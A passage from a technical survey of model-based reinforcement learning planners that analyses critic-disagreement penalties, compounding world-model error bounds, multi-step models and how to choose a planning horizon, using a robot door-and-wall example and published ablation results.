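The formula may explain this, because the penalty multiplies the mean by the standard deviation, and both grow with the reward. Doubling all rewards therefore doubles a plan's score but quadruples its penalty, and the reaching task has much larger rewards than the others. The formula also fails when values are negative, as they are with a reward of −1 per step. The penalty is then negative, so subtracting it raises the score as disagreement grows.

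PL-MPC, the system in *Beyond Policy Alignment*, avoids both problems. It measures the disagreement u as the standard deviation of the critics' estimates at the last imagined state, and uses the terminal value

V_term = Q(ŝ_H, a_H) − η(u) u, where η(u) = 0.5 / (1 + exp(−(u − m)/(d + ε))).

Here m and d are running estimates of the mean and standard deviation of recent disagreement, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose m = 2 and d = 1. A plan with an estimate of 10 and a disagreement of 2 has η = 0.25 and a terminal value of 9.5. A plan with an estimate of 12 and a disagreement of 6 has η = 0.49 and a terminal value of 9.05, so it now ranks lower. The penalty never exceeds half the disagreement, and it is zero if all the critics make the same mistake, as five straight-line critics would at the wall.

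PL-MPC builds on TD-M(PC)² with two further changes. Its critic learns from three-step targets, which use recorded rewards where they are available, and its actor gives extra weight to imitating high-return episodes. On balance-hard, the average return rose from 98 to 387, still less than half the target of 800. On hurdle, it rose from 199 to 466. Average returns rose on eight of the thirteen tasks and fell on five, with the largest falls on run (852 to 658) and sit-hard (821 to 635).

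To separate the effects, the paper removed one change at a time and trained each version three times.

| Version | balance-hard | hurdle |
|---|---|---|
| TD-M(PC)² | 98 ± 18 | 199 ± 13 |
| PL-MPC without the penalty | 206 ± 63 | 296 ± 21 |
| PL-MPC without three-step targets | 186 ± 51 | 530 ± 275 |
| PL-MPC without return-weighted imitation | 272 ± 221 | 231 ± 72 |
| Full PL-MPC | 387 ± 255 | 466 ± 200 |

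Adding the penalty to the other two changes raised the average by 181 on balance-hard and by 170 on hurdle. With three runs each and widely spread results, these differences have standard errors of about 150 and 115, so either could be due to chance. PL-MPC also gained most on these two tasks, so a benefit from the penalty was more likely to show there. The version without the penalty never completed either task, whereas full PL-MPC succeeded in 19 percent of episodes on each. The paper doesn't test TD-M(PC)² with only the penalty added.

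There is no such experiment for the run task, so it is unclear whether the penalty caused the fall there. The spread of 355 suggests that the training runs differed greatly. If there were three, scores of about 863, 863 and 248 would produce the reported figures, and a single failed run would explain the lower average. On sit-hard, the imitation term appears to have caused most of the fall. Starting it after 750,000 steps instead of 200,000 raised the score from 635 to 805, with the penalty still in place.

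PL-MPC also applies its disagreement penalty while collecting training data, which steers the agent away from the states where its critics most need correction. POLO's exploration method steers the agent toward such states. Using disagreement as a bonus during training and as a penalty afterwards would avoid this problem, but it would still rely on the critics disagreeing wherever they are wrong.

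## How model errors grow over simulated steps

Even an exact critic gives the wrong terminal value if the planner applies it to the wrong state. Most world models predict one step at a time, so every input in a rollout after the first is a prediction. *SkyJEPA* (2026), a paper on controlling quadrotors, explains that from the second step on, the input already contains the error accumulated so far. This growth in error is called compounding error.

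### How far the error can grow

Suppose a robot is tipping over, and each time step multiplies its tilt by 1.1. The world model also multiplies the tilt by 1.1 but then adds 0.01. After one step, the prediction is off by 0.01. The second step multiplies this error by 1.1, to 0.011, and adds another 0.01, for a total of 0.021. After the third step, the error is about 0.033.

For the general case, let f be the real environment, f̂ the world model, and e_k the distance between the imagined and the true state after k steps with the same actions. Assume that a single prediction from a true state is off by at most ε. Assume also that one application of the model stretches the distance between two states by at most a factor L, which is the model's Lipschitz constant. Adding and subtracting f̂(s_k, a_k), the prediction the model would make from the true state, gives

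e_{k+1} ≤ ‖f̂(ŝ_k, a_k) − f̂(s_k, a_k)‖ + ‖f̂(s_k, a_k) − f(s_k, a_k)‖ ≤ L e_k + ε.

L e_k is the old error after stretching, and ε is the new error. The rollout starts from the true state, so e_0 = 0. Then e_1 ≤ ε, e_2 ≤ ε(1 + L), e_3 ≤ ε(1 + L + L²), and after H steps

e_H ≤ ε (L^H − 1)/(L − 1),

or Hε if L = 1. *Predictive but Not Plannable* uses this argument to show that training on single steps controls a planner's rollouts only indirectly. For ε = 0.01, the bound takes these values.

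| L | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 11.6 |

With L = 0.9, the error never exceeds ε/(1 − L) = 0.1, however long the rollout is. Marbles settling in a bowl behave this way, because they end up close together even when released at different points. With L = 1.1, halving ε halves the bound at 50 steps to 5.8, while lowering L to 1 instead cuts it to 0.5.

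*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) proves a version of the bound that also covers random environments. If ε holds at every state, L can be the smaller of the model's constant and the environment's. The bound is exact for some linear systems, including the tipping robot. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists limiting the model's Lipschitz constant as one way to reduce compounding error. However, a model with a low limit can't reproduce situations where small differences grow in the real environment, so its one-step error rises in those situations.

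Obstacles make L large. Asadi and colleagues give the example of a grid world where L = 2. If an obstacle blocks a robot in one cell but not a robot in the neighbouring cell, the same action can leave the first in place and move the second away, which doubles the distance between them. With L = 2 and ε = 0.01, the bound reaches 10.2 after ten steps. If a gripper closes on a block in one position but misses it in a very slightly different one, the outcome changes discontinuously and no finite L exists.

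Real errors can be much smaller than the bound because errors in different directions partly cancel. But ε has to bound the error in every state the candidate plans pass through, including unfamiliar ones. The average error on recorded data can be much lower than ε, which is one reason it is a poor guide to planning.

### When outcomes are random

If the model predicts probabilities, we can compare its distribution over states with the real one using the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same event. Suppose this distance is at most ε for the next state, whatever the current state and action. If we run the model and the environment side by side so that they agree as often as possible, they separate with probability at most ε at each step. The probability that they have separated after t steps is at most 1 −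 (1 − ε)^t, which is at most tε. For ε = 0.01, the first bound is 18 percent after 20 steps and 39 percent after 50. *Model-Based Decentralized Policy Optimization* (2023) derives the bound tε differently, by showing that each step adds at most ε to the gap from the step before.

This bound contains no L because total variation ignores how far apart two states are. A deterministic model that is always a millimetre off has ε = 1, the same as one that is always a mile off. The bound is more useful for a model that is usually exactly right but occasionally wrong, for example about whether a door is open.

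If no reward is larger than r_max in size, a gap of tε between the distributions changes the expected reward at step t by at most 2 r_max tε. Discounting and adding up over an endless rollout gives a maximum error in the return of

2 r_max ε γ/(1 − γ)².

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) derives this bound with extra terms for changes in the policy. With r_max = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 1.8 at γ = 0.9, where two returns can differ by at most 20. At γ = 0.99 it is 198 out of a possible 200, so it guarantees almost nothing. The error grows with the square of the effective horizon because later states are both less accurate and more numerous. The survey *World Models* (2026) notes that if the agent simulates only k steps from a real state, the part of the bound due to model error grows in proportion to k.

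### How a wrong state changes the score

Suppose the critic is exact. The error in a plan's score is then

Σ_{k=0}^{H−1} γ^k [r(g, ŝ_k) − r(g, s_k)] + γ^H [V(ŝ_H) − V(s_H)].

The sum contains the wrong rewards along the path, and the last term is the error from applying a correct critic to the wrong state. If an imagined state could never occur, it has no true reward or value, so the score uses whatever the reward function and critic return for it.

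In the example with the door and the wall, the exact critic scored the door plan at −7.18 and the wall plan at −8.50. If the world model gets the last step of the wall plan slightly wrong and puts the robot just behind the wall instead of just in front of it, the walk to the goal is 4 steps instead of 15. The critic correctly values that position at −3.44 instead of −7.94. This raises the wall plan's score to −5.22, which is better than the door plan's, so the planner sends the robot to the wall.

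The straight-line critic also gave the wall plan −5.22, so we can't tell from the score whether the critic or the world model is at fault. If the world model instead gives the passage a probability, and the planner averages the scores accordingly, any probability above 40 percent reverses the ranking.

All the rewards in this rollout are correct, because the robot receives a penalty of 1 per step on either side of the wall. If the goal were right behind the wall, the model would also wrongly predict that the robot reaches it, and the penalties would stop too early.

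The model might instead predict that the robot is inside the wall. No recording contains that position, so the critic has no data on its value. If the critic's estimate is halfway between the values on the two sides, the wall plan scores −6.86 and still wins. A longer rollout makes this worse because the impossible state becomes the input for the next prediction. In *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019) call such inputs "fake" and point out that a one-step model is unprepared for them.

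Model errors can also make a good plan look bad. *Beyond the Next Step* (Du, Zhang et al., 2026) shows a 100-step rollout by LeWorldModel on TwoRoom, the task with two rooms and a doorway. The real agent walks through the doorway, but with the same actions the imagined agent stays in the first room. A planner relying on that rollout would give the plan no credit for reaching the second room.

### Predicting several steps at once

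A multi-step model avoids using predictions as inputs. In the version by Asadi and colleagues, H separate functions each take the real starting state. The first predicts the state after one action, the second the state after two, and so on. This suits a planner that scores fixed candidate plans, because each plan specifies all its actions in advance and the reward terms require every intermediate state.

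For deterministic environments, they prove bounds on the value error with both kinds of model. The main term is proportional to H(H−1)/2 for the one-step model and to H − 1 for the multi-step model. At H = 8, these factors are 28 and 7. The comparison assumes that the error of a direct prediction grows slowly with the number of steps it covers. On three small control tasks, with up to eight steps of simulation and 100 runs each, agents learned at least as well with the multi-step model. In one of these tasks, a lunar landing, using the multi-step model to choose actions helped most midway through training. Early on, both the model and the critic were poor, and by the end the critic was good enough without the model.

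The extra functions take more training, although the total running time less than doubled. They also have more to learn, because four possible actions give 65,536 different eight-action sequences, and most will be missing from the data.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024, *Diffusion World Model*) used a diffusion model to generate a whole sequence of states and rewards together. They tested it on nine datasets of simulated walking and running robots, with five training runs for each. The agent learned only from recorded data, and the generated rewards helped train its critic. With a one-step model, returns were usually highest with one or two simulated steps and fell as the number of steps rose to five. With a diffusion model trained on 32-step sequences, returns stayed fairly high up to 31 steps.

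The table gives average returns at the best settings, where 1 is expert performance. TD3+BC and IQL are standard methods for learning from fixed data. The transformer is a sequence model that still predicts one step at a time.

| Learning method | One-step model | Transformer | Diffusion model | No model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 0.368 | 0.442 | 0.679 | 0.693 |
| IQL | 0.432 | 0.519 | 0.641 | 0.601 |
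| Q-learning with uncertainty penalty | 0.537 | — | 0.610 | — |

The transformer's results suggest that modelling sequences doesn't alone explain the diffusion model's advantage. But the rollouts also followed different actions. The one-step model simulated the actor's choices, which can be unlike anything in the data, while the diffusion model generated sequences resembling the recordings. Those unfamiliar actions may explain some of the decline with the one-step model. The longer simulations also brought little benefit. The 32-step model did only marginally better than an 8-step one, and TD3+BC did about as well with no model.

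A planner couldn't use this diffusion model to compare whole plans. The model's inputs are the current state, the first action and a desired return, but no later actions, so two plans with the same first action get the same prediction. Each prediction also takes a lot of computation, because the model removes noise over several rounds.

The variable-length model of Du and colleagues takes all the actions. It extends LeWorldModel so that one network can predict 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 steps ahead. They tried five ways of dividing a 25-step plan into jumps, and the table gives the success rate of each for goals 100 steps away.

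| Task | LeWorldModel | Variable-length model, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 36% | 52–68% |
| Cube | 42% | 40–50% |
| PushT | 8% | 2–12% |

The gain on TwoRoom, from 36 to 68 percent, uses the best of the five choices, but even the worst beat LeWorldModel there. On the other two tasks, some choices did worse than LeWorldModel.

It is less clear that compounding error explains the gain. LeWorldModel already predicts five steps at a time, so a 25-step plan needs only five predictions. Singh found little prediction error over that range and traced the failures on TwoRoom to latent distance. Du and colleagues still use latent distance as the score, but their training also changes the encoder and therefore the distances, which could explain the gain instead. They don't report running the variable-length model five steps at a time, which would have separated the two explanations.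 Their figure for LeWorldModel is also well above the 7 to 14 percent that other groups measured at this distance, so the evaluations differ in other ways.

Training on all the lengths from the start was less stable, so Du and colleagues introduced the longer ones gradually. This raised performance by 4 percentage points on TwoRoom at 100 steps but lowered it by 6 to 8 points on Cube at intermediate distances.

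Long jumps can also be less accurate over short periods. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) compared two models trained on recordings of robot arms. The model with short steps was more accurate up to 1 second ahead, while a single jump by the other model was more accurate beyond about 1.5 seconds. A jump also skips the states in between. A planner that scores only the final state doesn't need them, but one that adds up rewards needs either those states or a prediction of the total reward during the jump.

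### Training on the model's own predictions

Another solution is to keep the one-step model but train it to correct errors from earlier steps. In the method that Talvitie extends, the model and the environment run in parallel with the same actions, and the model learns to predict the next real state from its current simulated one.

The guarantee for this method requires the same conditions as Talvitie's bound on reward error, including a deterministic environment. Randomness can make the training examples misleading. If the imagined robot turns left at a junction and the real one happens to turn right, the model learns that a robot in the left corridor jumps to the right corridor.

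In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on robot manipulation. A pretrained robot policy proposes 50 actions, and a small second policy learns to correct them by practising inside a latent world model that predicts five steps at a time. They trained the world model in three ways and compared the results on LIBERO Long, a set of long simulated manipulation tasks. Image quality measures how closely decoded predictions match real images after 100 steps, averaged over ten recordings.

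| Inputs during world-model training | Predictions corrected | Image quality | Success of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real states only | Each next state | 15.53 dB | 61.4% |
| Own predictions fed back | The last in each window | 23.84 dB | 68.0% |
| Own predictions fed back | All in each window | 25.22 dB | 71.2% |

Ten decibels correspond to a tenfold reduction in squared error. In the examples that Tang and colleagues show, the model trained only on real states began to make large errors after about 50 steps.

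They also varied the length of the imagined rollouts used for practice. With the best world model, 50 steps gave better results than 25 or 10. This need not contradict the decline that Ding and colleagues saw with one-step models, because 50 steps here means only ten predictions, by a model trained to withstand its own errors. Long rollouts also had an advantage because the policy earned a reward only for finishing the task, and the training target left out the critic's estimate of what would follow the rollout. A short rollout from early in the task therefore usually ended with no reward and no credit for progress. Tang and colleagues likewise suggest that longer rollouts helped by reaching success more often. A planner with a good critic gets credit for progress even in a short rollout, so it may gain less from simulating further.

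This kind of training takes more computation because the predictions must run one after another, and in Tang and colleagues' version each update works back through the whole chain of predictions. The model's errors also change as it learns, so the imagined inputs must be regenerated regularly.

### Short rollouts and disagreement penalties

An agent can avoid long rollouts instead of improving them. Janner and colleagues start many short rollouts from states the agent has actually visited, and train the policy on the results. The agent can then practise the end of a 1,000-step task without simulating the 999 steps before it. Their method learned faster than earlier model-based methods and matched the final performance of the best model-free ones.

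Their first bound for this procedure is highest at a rollout length of zero, which means not using the model. The bound assumes that the model gets much worse as soon as the policy changes. When they measured this, models trained on more data lost less accuracy under new policies, and a bound using that measurement can be highest at a rollout length above zero. For a planner, which always starts from the present state, the equivalent of a short rollout is a small H. This limits the model's errors but makes the score depend more on the critic.

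Rollout length can also vary with the state. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) adapts rollouts to the model's uncertainty. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) learns to predict how much error will accumulate from each state, as a critic does for reward.

One way to estimate uncertainty is to train several world models (an ensemble) and compare their predictions, as with critics. Janner and colleagues use an ensemble in which each model predicts an average next state and a spread. The spread represents randomness in the environment, while disagreement between the models suggests a lack of data. They pick one model at random for each simulated step, so a policy can't easily exploit one model's mistake throughout a rollout.

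The planner can also penalise disagreement between world models. Suppose three of five models predict that the robot passes through the wall. The wall plan then scores −5.22 three times and −8.50 twice, for an average of −6.53, which beats the door plan's −7.18. Subtracting the standard deviation of the five scores, 1.61, lowers the wall plan's score to −8.14. If all five models agree about the door, the door plan has no penalty and wins.

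Ding and colleagues describe two established ways to handle model uncertainty when learning from fixed data. MOPO subtracts the model's uncertainty from the reward at each imagined step. MOReL ends the rollout with a negative reward when uncertainty is too high. In their results, the one-step model did best with a penalty, scoring 0.537 against 0.368 and 0.432, but the learning methods also differed between these results, so the penalty may not be the reason. The diffusion model did worst with a penalty.

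An ensemble multiplies the computation needed for training, and for simulation too if every model scores every plan. The penalty lowers the score of good plans that lead through unfamiliar states, and someone has to choose its weight. In the example, the planner would still send the robot to the wall at any weight below 0.4. Like the penalty on critics, this penalty doesn't guard against a mistake that all the models share.

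### Predicting value instead of appearance

The size of an error in the state says little about its effect on the score. If the model puts the robot a tenth of a step too far forward in the corridor after the door, its value changes by about 0.04. If the same error carries it through the wall, its value changes by 4.50. Training on position treats the two errors as equal. A model can instead learn to minimise

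(r̂ − r)² + [V(ŝ′) − V(s′)]²,

where r̂ is the predicted reward and s′ the real next state. The error at the wall then counts more than 10,000 times as much as the one in the corridor.

A value-equivalent model predicts the right rewards and values, whether or not its states resemble the environment's. MuZero works on this principle, and Talvitie's bound on reward error is consistent with it.

But rewards and values carry much less information than full observations. Janner and colleagues warn that methods that don't require realistic predictions may therefore need more experience, even if they eventually perform well. The model may also discard details that a new goal would make important. And it can only be as good as the critic it learns from. The straight-line critic gives almost the same value to both sides of the wall, so training with it would do little to stop the model from predicting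 the passage.

### What replanning resets

Replanning removes accumulated error from the starting state. If the robot observes its state and replans after each action, e_0 returns to zero each time, and the robot never takes a later action without a new observation. The benefit is smaller when it replans less often. In Du and colleagues' tests, the planner carried out all 25 steps of a plan before making another, so with a budget of 50 steps it could replan only once.

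But each new plan still relies on H predictions, and the planner needs all of them to choose even the first action. In the example, the robot reaches the wall and replans from its correct position. The model still predicts that the robot can walk through the wall, so three steps forward seem to leave it one step from the goal, for a score of −3.44. The route back to the door scores −7.94. The robot pushes against the wall, observes that it hasn't moved, and keeps making the same choice until the world model learns from the failed attempts.

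## Choosing how many steps to simulate

In the example with the door and the wall, the right horizon depends on which part of the planner is wrong. If the world model is perfect but the critic uses straight-line distance, the planner has to simulate at least 9 steps to be sure of choosing the door. At 9 steps, walking to the wall and waiting there scores as a 13-step trip (9 simulated steps plus the critic's estimate of 4), while the route through the door scores as at most 12 steps, its true length. If the critic is exact but the model lets the robot through the wall on the third step, the planner has to stop after 2 steps, before the mistake enters the rollout. If both parts are wrong, no horizon works, because any rollout long enough to make up for the critic's error also includes the model's mistake.

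The standard theorem for this planner supports the claim that a longer horizon relies less on the critic and more on the model. It does not support the conclusion usually drawn from this claim and from cases like these, that some intermediate horizon should balance the critic's error against the model's.

### Bounds for one step and for H steps

In 1994 Satinder Singh and Richard Yee proved a bound for a planner that simulates one step with a perfect model. If the critic's estimate is never more than ε_v from the optimal value, the planner's return falls short of the optimal return by at most

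2γ ε_v/(1−γ).

Sikchi and colleagues extend this to H steps and an imperfect model. Their theorem for LOOP is

loss ≤ 2/(1−γ^H) × [C + ε_p/2 + γ^H ε_v], where C = R_max ε_m Σ_{t=0}^{H−1} t γ^t + γ^H H ε_m V_max.

- The loss is the optimal return minus the planner's return.
- ε_v is the critic's largest error in any state, relative to the optimal value. Most critics estimate the actor's value, so ε_v also includes the actor's own shortfall.
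- ε_m is the largest total variation distance between the model's prediction of the next state and the real distribution, over all states and actions.
- ε_p is the amount by which the plan that the search finds falls short of the best plan, judged by the model and critic.
- R_max is the largest reward per step and V_max is the critic's largest estimate. Neither rewards nor estimates go below zero.

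The 2 appears because the critic can underrate the end of the best plan by ε_v and overrate the end of a worse plan by the same amount. C limits the error that the model adds to the score. It relies on the last section's result that the real and imagined distributions differ by at most tε_m after t steps. For simplicity, the proof assumes the agent carries out all H actions before it plans again. A new plan starts every H steps, so the total loss is 1 + γ^H + γ^(2H) + … = 1/(1−γ^H) times the loss from one plan. With H = 1, a perfect model and a perfect search, the theorem reduces to Singh and Yee's bound.

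Suppose γ = 0.99, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the critic is off by up to 10. The critic's part of the bound, 2γ^H ε_v/(1−γ^H), is then 1,980 at H = 1, 653 at H = 3, 189 at H = 10 and 31 at H = 50. An agent can't lose more than 100, the value of earning a reward of 1 at every step forever. The critic's part alone exceeds that maximum until H = 19, where it drops to 95, so the bound is uninformative at shorter horizons. TD-MPC2 normally simulates three steps, far fewer than 19.

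### The model term does not depend on the horizon

The theorem seems to weigh a model term that grows with H against a critic term that shrinks. But if V_max takes its natural value of R_max/(1−γ), the growth cancels. The two parts of C, without the common factor R_max ε_m, are

Σ_{t=0}^{H−1} t γ^t = [γ − Hγ^H + (H−1)γ^(H+1)]/(1−γ)²

and

Hγ^H/(1−γ) = [Hγ^H − Hγ^(H+1)]/(1−γ)².

They add up to γ(1−γ^H)/(1−γ)². The factor 1−γ^H cancels against the one in front of the bracket, and the model's part of the bound becomes

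2γ ε_m R_max/(1−γ)².

The model's part of the bound is the same at H = 1 and H = 1,000, because an agent that carries out whole plans simulates each step it takes exactly once, however long the plans are. In the example, with ε_m = 0.001, this part is 19.8. The critic's part falls as H grows, and so does the search's part, ε_p/(1−γ^H), if ε_p stays fixed. Under that condition, a longer horizon always tightens this form of the bound.

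*Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Bhardwaj, Choudhury and Boots, 2020) proves a similar bound in which the model term does grow with H. It grows because the proof uses a looser estimate, assigning every simulated step an error proportional to H, the length of the whole rollout, whereas the LOOP theorem assigns step t an error proportional to t. The growth therefore isn't evidence that long rollouts do more harm.

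A smaller V_max also makes the bound lowest at an intermediate horizon again. With V_max = 20, a critic error of at most 1, and ε_m still at 0.001, the LOOP bound (with perfect search) falls from 202 at H = 1 to 10.6 at H = 50, then rises to 15.2 at H = 200. This case is realistic because real values are often far below R_max/(1−γ). However, much of the rise occurs because the formula still allows a reward of 1 at every simulated step, which is impossible if no state is worth more than 20.

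### Replanning after every action

Most planners replan after each action, which weakens the guarantee. The model and critic together can misjudge the value of a first action by at most C + γ^H ε_v, so choosing the wrong one costs at most twice that. A planner that replans can incur this cost at every step instead of once every H steps. With perfect search and V_max = R_max/(1−γ), this gives

loss ≤ 2/(1−γ) × [(1−γ^H) A + γ^H ε_v], where A = γ ε_m R_max/(1−γ)².

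If the model is perfect, A is zero and only the critic's part remains. In the example, the critic's part is 1,941 at H = 3 and 1,210 at H = 50, and it doesn't drop below 100 until H = 299. So most of the improvement in the LOOP bound at short horizons came from carrying out the whole plan.

In the worst case, a robot puts off a job forever. Suppose it simulates three steps, and the critic overrates states two steps into the job and underrates states three steps into it. A plan that waits one step and then starts the job ends two steps into it, so it can score higher than a plan that starts now. The robot waits one step, replans, and faces the same comparison. If it carried out the whole plan instead, it would start after one step. In practice replanning usually helps, because new observations correct prediction errors and a critic's errors rarely follow this pattern.

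The bracket in the formula is a weighted average of A and ε_v, where A is the largest error the model could cause if the planner simulated forever and used no critic. Each additional step lowers the bound if the critic's error is larger than A and raises it if the error is smaller, so again no intermediate horizon is best. With ε_m = 0.001, A is 9.9, so the bound is lowest at the longest possible horizon if the critic is off by 10, and at H = 1 if it is off by 5.

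That changes if the model's error rises with depth. Let ε_k be the largest error in the model's prediction of step k, over the states that rollouts reach at that depth. Adding step H + 1 to the rollout lowers the bound only if

ε_{H+1} < (1−γ)² ε_v/(γ R_max),

which is about 0.001 in the example. If the model is more accurate than this near the start of a rollout and less accurate further on, the best horizon lies where its error crosses the threshold. Such a rise is likely, because rollouts drift away from the states in the training data. Search can produce a best horizon too, since ε_p normally grows with the length of the plan. A robot with six motors has 18 numbers to choose at H = 3 and 120 at H = 20.

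### Experiments with a critic and without one

The latent world model in *HaM-World* (2026) scores plans with the formula in this reference and searches for them with CEM, normally at H = 6. One experiment varied only the horizon, using the same trained networks throughout. The last column shows the model's squared prediction error after 20 steps.

| Task | Return at H = 6 | Best return | Return at H = 20 | Error after 20 steps |
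|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole Swingup | 58.9 | 63.6 (H = 12) | 61.7 | 7.30 |
| Cheetah Run | 184.4 | 196.2 (H = 14) | 168.1 | 9.45 |
| Finger Spin | 254.0 | 254.0 (H = 6) | 36.0 | 11.55 |
| Reacher Easy | 150.6 | 150.6 (H = 6) | 126.0 | 14.05 |

The best horizons lie between 6 and 14, and at H = 20 three of the four tasks do worse than at H = 6. Planning at H = 20 takes 3.2 to 4.6 times as long. The paper attributes the losses to compounding error, but the table only partly supports this. Return fell by 86 percent on Finger Spin and 16 percent on Reacher, although the model's error was larger on Reacher. The planner also kept the same 128 candidates per round at every horizon, so it searched longer plans less thoroughly. That doesn't explain the order of the losses either, because Cheetah has the most motors, and so the most actions to search over, but its return fell by only 9 percent.

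The experiment also favours H = 6, because the agent had collected its training data with that horizon and its training sequences were only 8 steps long. The gains at H = 12 and H = 14 are 8 and 6 percent, not much more than the spread between training runs at H = 6. The collapse on Finger Spin is the clearest result, and it shows that an otherwise working planner can fail when the horizon is well beyond the training length.

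By contrast, Alrasheed and colleagues found that simulating 30 steps worked better than simulating 5. On their sixteen robot-arm tasks, with an image of the completed task as the target and replanning at every step, the success rate rose from 30 percent with 5 steps to 52 percent with 30. The longer rollouts took six times as much computation, but the planner still succeeded in 47 percent of attempts when it simulated 17 candidates for 30 steps, which takes about as much computation as 100 candidates for 5. The world model had trained on rollouts of only five steps, so it stayed useful well beyond its training length.

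The two results are compatible because Alrasheed and colleagues' planner has no critic. Its distance score barely separates plans that end far from the target, and an expert needs 16 to 53 steps to finish these tasks. To test ranking alone, they compared an expert's actions with 100 random alternatives for a target 20 steps ahead. On average, 33 percent of the random alternatives scored better than the expert with 5 simulated steps, 16 percent with 10, and none with 20.

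Model error still limited how much the longer rollouts helped. For targets 20 steps ahead on eight of the tasks, going from 5 to 20 simulated steps at equal computation raised success from 17 to 29 percent. When the simulator replaced the model and true distance was the score, success rose from 4 to 46 percent. On one task, opening a drawer, the longer rollout with fewer candidates lowered success from 100 to 75 percent.

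Moving the target closer worked better than simulating more steps. With five-step rollouts and subgoals five steps ahead, the planner succeeded in 76 percent of attempts. The subgoals came from an expert's solution of the same episode, which a robot wouldn't normally have. A good critic could serve the same purpose as these subgoals.

Sikchi and colleagues tested whether simulation adds anything to an already trained critic. They planned with critics from CRR and PLAS, two methods that learn from fixed datasets, on simulated walking and running robots. Average scores were 16 percent higher than with CRR's own actor and 29 percent higher than with PLAS's. The gain ranged from 76 percent on one dataset for a one-legged robot to about 1 percent or less on some datasets for a running robot. They compared the planner with the actors, not with a one-step planner, so part of the gain may come from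 searching over actions rather than from simulating more steps.

### Longer rollouts in critic training

Simulated rollouts of the actor can also replace recorded experience in the critic's n-step targets. Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues (2023), in *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much this helps when the model is perfect. They used the simulator as the model on five control tasks, with horizons from 0 to 30 and nine training runs per setting.

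Returns improved with the first few steps and usually peaked at about H = 5. More steps didn't help and sometimes hurt. A learned model did almost as well as the simulator, so compounding error can't explain the early peak. Targets built from recorded rewards, without a model, also did about as well. *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods* (Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues, 2024) extended the study to four simplified Atari games. In its combined results for the control tasks, only critic training with the simulator gained from rollouts, by at most about 20 percent.

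A planner may still benefit from simulating more than five steps, because it uses rollouts differently from critic training. In critic training, each rollout follows the actor's actions and estimates the value of one policy. A critic trained without simulation can learn the same values from more data, so longer rollouts mainly save time. A planner compares different sequences of actions, including some the actor would never take, and acts on the result immediately. With a perfect model and the straight-line critic, for example, increasing H from 3 to 9 corrects the robot's next decision without further training.

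Longer rollouts can speed up learning more when planning produces the training targets. *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (Efroni, Ghavamzadeh and Mannor, 2019) analyses an agent that has an exact model, plans h steps ahead and updates its stored values with the result. The bound on the experience it needs falls roughly in proportion to 1/h, while the computation per episode rises. The proof applies to a table of values that all start too high, so it gives little guidance on how a neural-network critic would behave.

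### Lowering the discount factor when data are scarce

A planner can also look less far ahead by lowering γ, which reduces the weight of distant rewards in both the rollout and the critic's estimate.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, showed that a lower γ can give better results even when the true objective uses a higher one. Their planner estimates a model from n samples of each state and action, then computes the best policy for that model using a discount factor γ. They judge the policy in the real environment with the true factor, γ_eval. If the rewards are known, the loss is, with probability at least 1−δ, at most

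(γ_eval − γ) R_max/[(1−γ_eval)(1−γ)] + 2R_max/(1−γ)² × √[log(2|S||A||Π|/δ)/(2n)].

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ for some set of transition probabilities. The first term is the loss from undervaluing distant rewards. It equals R_max times the difference between the two effective horizons, so it is 90 for γ = 0.9, γ_eval = 0.99 and R_max = 1. The second term is the loss from the inaccurate model, which grows with γ and shrinks with more data.

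Jiang and colleagues attribute the benefit to less overfitting. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward matters, so the same policy is optimal whatever the transitions are, barring ties. As γ grows, the number of policies that could be optimal under some set of transitions, |Π|, can reach at least |A|^(|S|−2), or 256 for 10 states and 2 actions. With more candidate policies, the planner is more likely to pick one that looks good only because of chance errors in the model.

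They tested this on randomly generated environments with 10 states and 2 actions, with γ_eval = 0.99. As γ rose, performance in the estimated model kept improving, but performance in the real environment improved and then got worse. The best γ was higher with more data. These experiments are better evidence than the bound, which is very loose. At γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, the bound can stay above the largest possible loss of 100 until there are about 2,700 samples of each state-action pair, while the effect appeared in experiments with 2 to 20.

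The result doesn't transfer directly to a planner with a learned critic, because Jiang and colleagues' planner solves the whole problem inside the model. The critic would also need retraining with the new γ. A lower γ also makes gambles on arrival time more attractive, as shown earlier. For accurate models, *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari) identifies properties of the rewards and transitions that limit the loss from a short horizon.

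### Averaging over horizons

Instead of choosing one horizon, a planner can score each plan at several and average the results. Bhardwaj and colleagues use the weights of the λ-return. If Q_i is the score with i simulated steps followed by the critic, the combined score is

Q^λ = (1−λ) Σ_{i=0}^{H−1} λ^i Q_i + λ^H Q_H.

At λ = 0 the score depends only on the critic, and at λ = 1 it is the usual H-step score. Suppose the robot has an exact critic, but its model predicts that it will pass through the wall on the third step.

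| Steps simulated | Door plan | Wall plan | Weight at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7.18 | −7.18 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −7.18 | −7.71 | 0.25 |
| 2 | −7.18 | −8.15 | 0.125 |
| 3 | −7.18 | −5.22 | 0.125 |

The three-step score alone favours the wall plan. At λ = 0.5, the wall plan averages −7.19 and the door plan wins by 0.01. At λ = 0.8, the mistaken three-step score has a weight of 0.51, and the wall plan wins with −6.38. Averaging works at λ = 0.5 because the critic evaluates the plan before the model makes its mistake. It does harm if the critic is less accurate than the model, because it gives the critic more weight.

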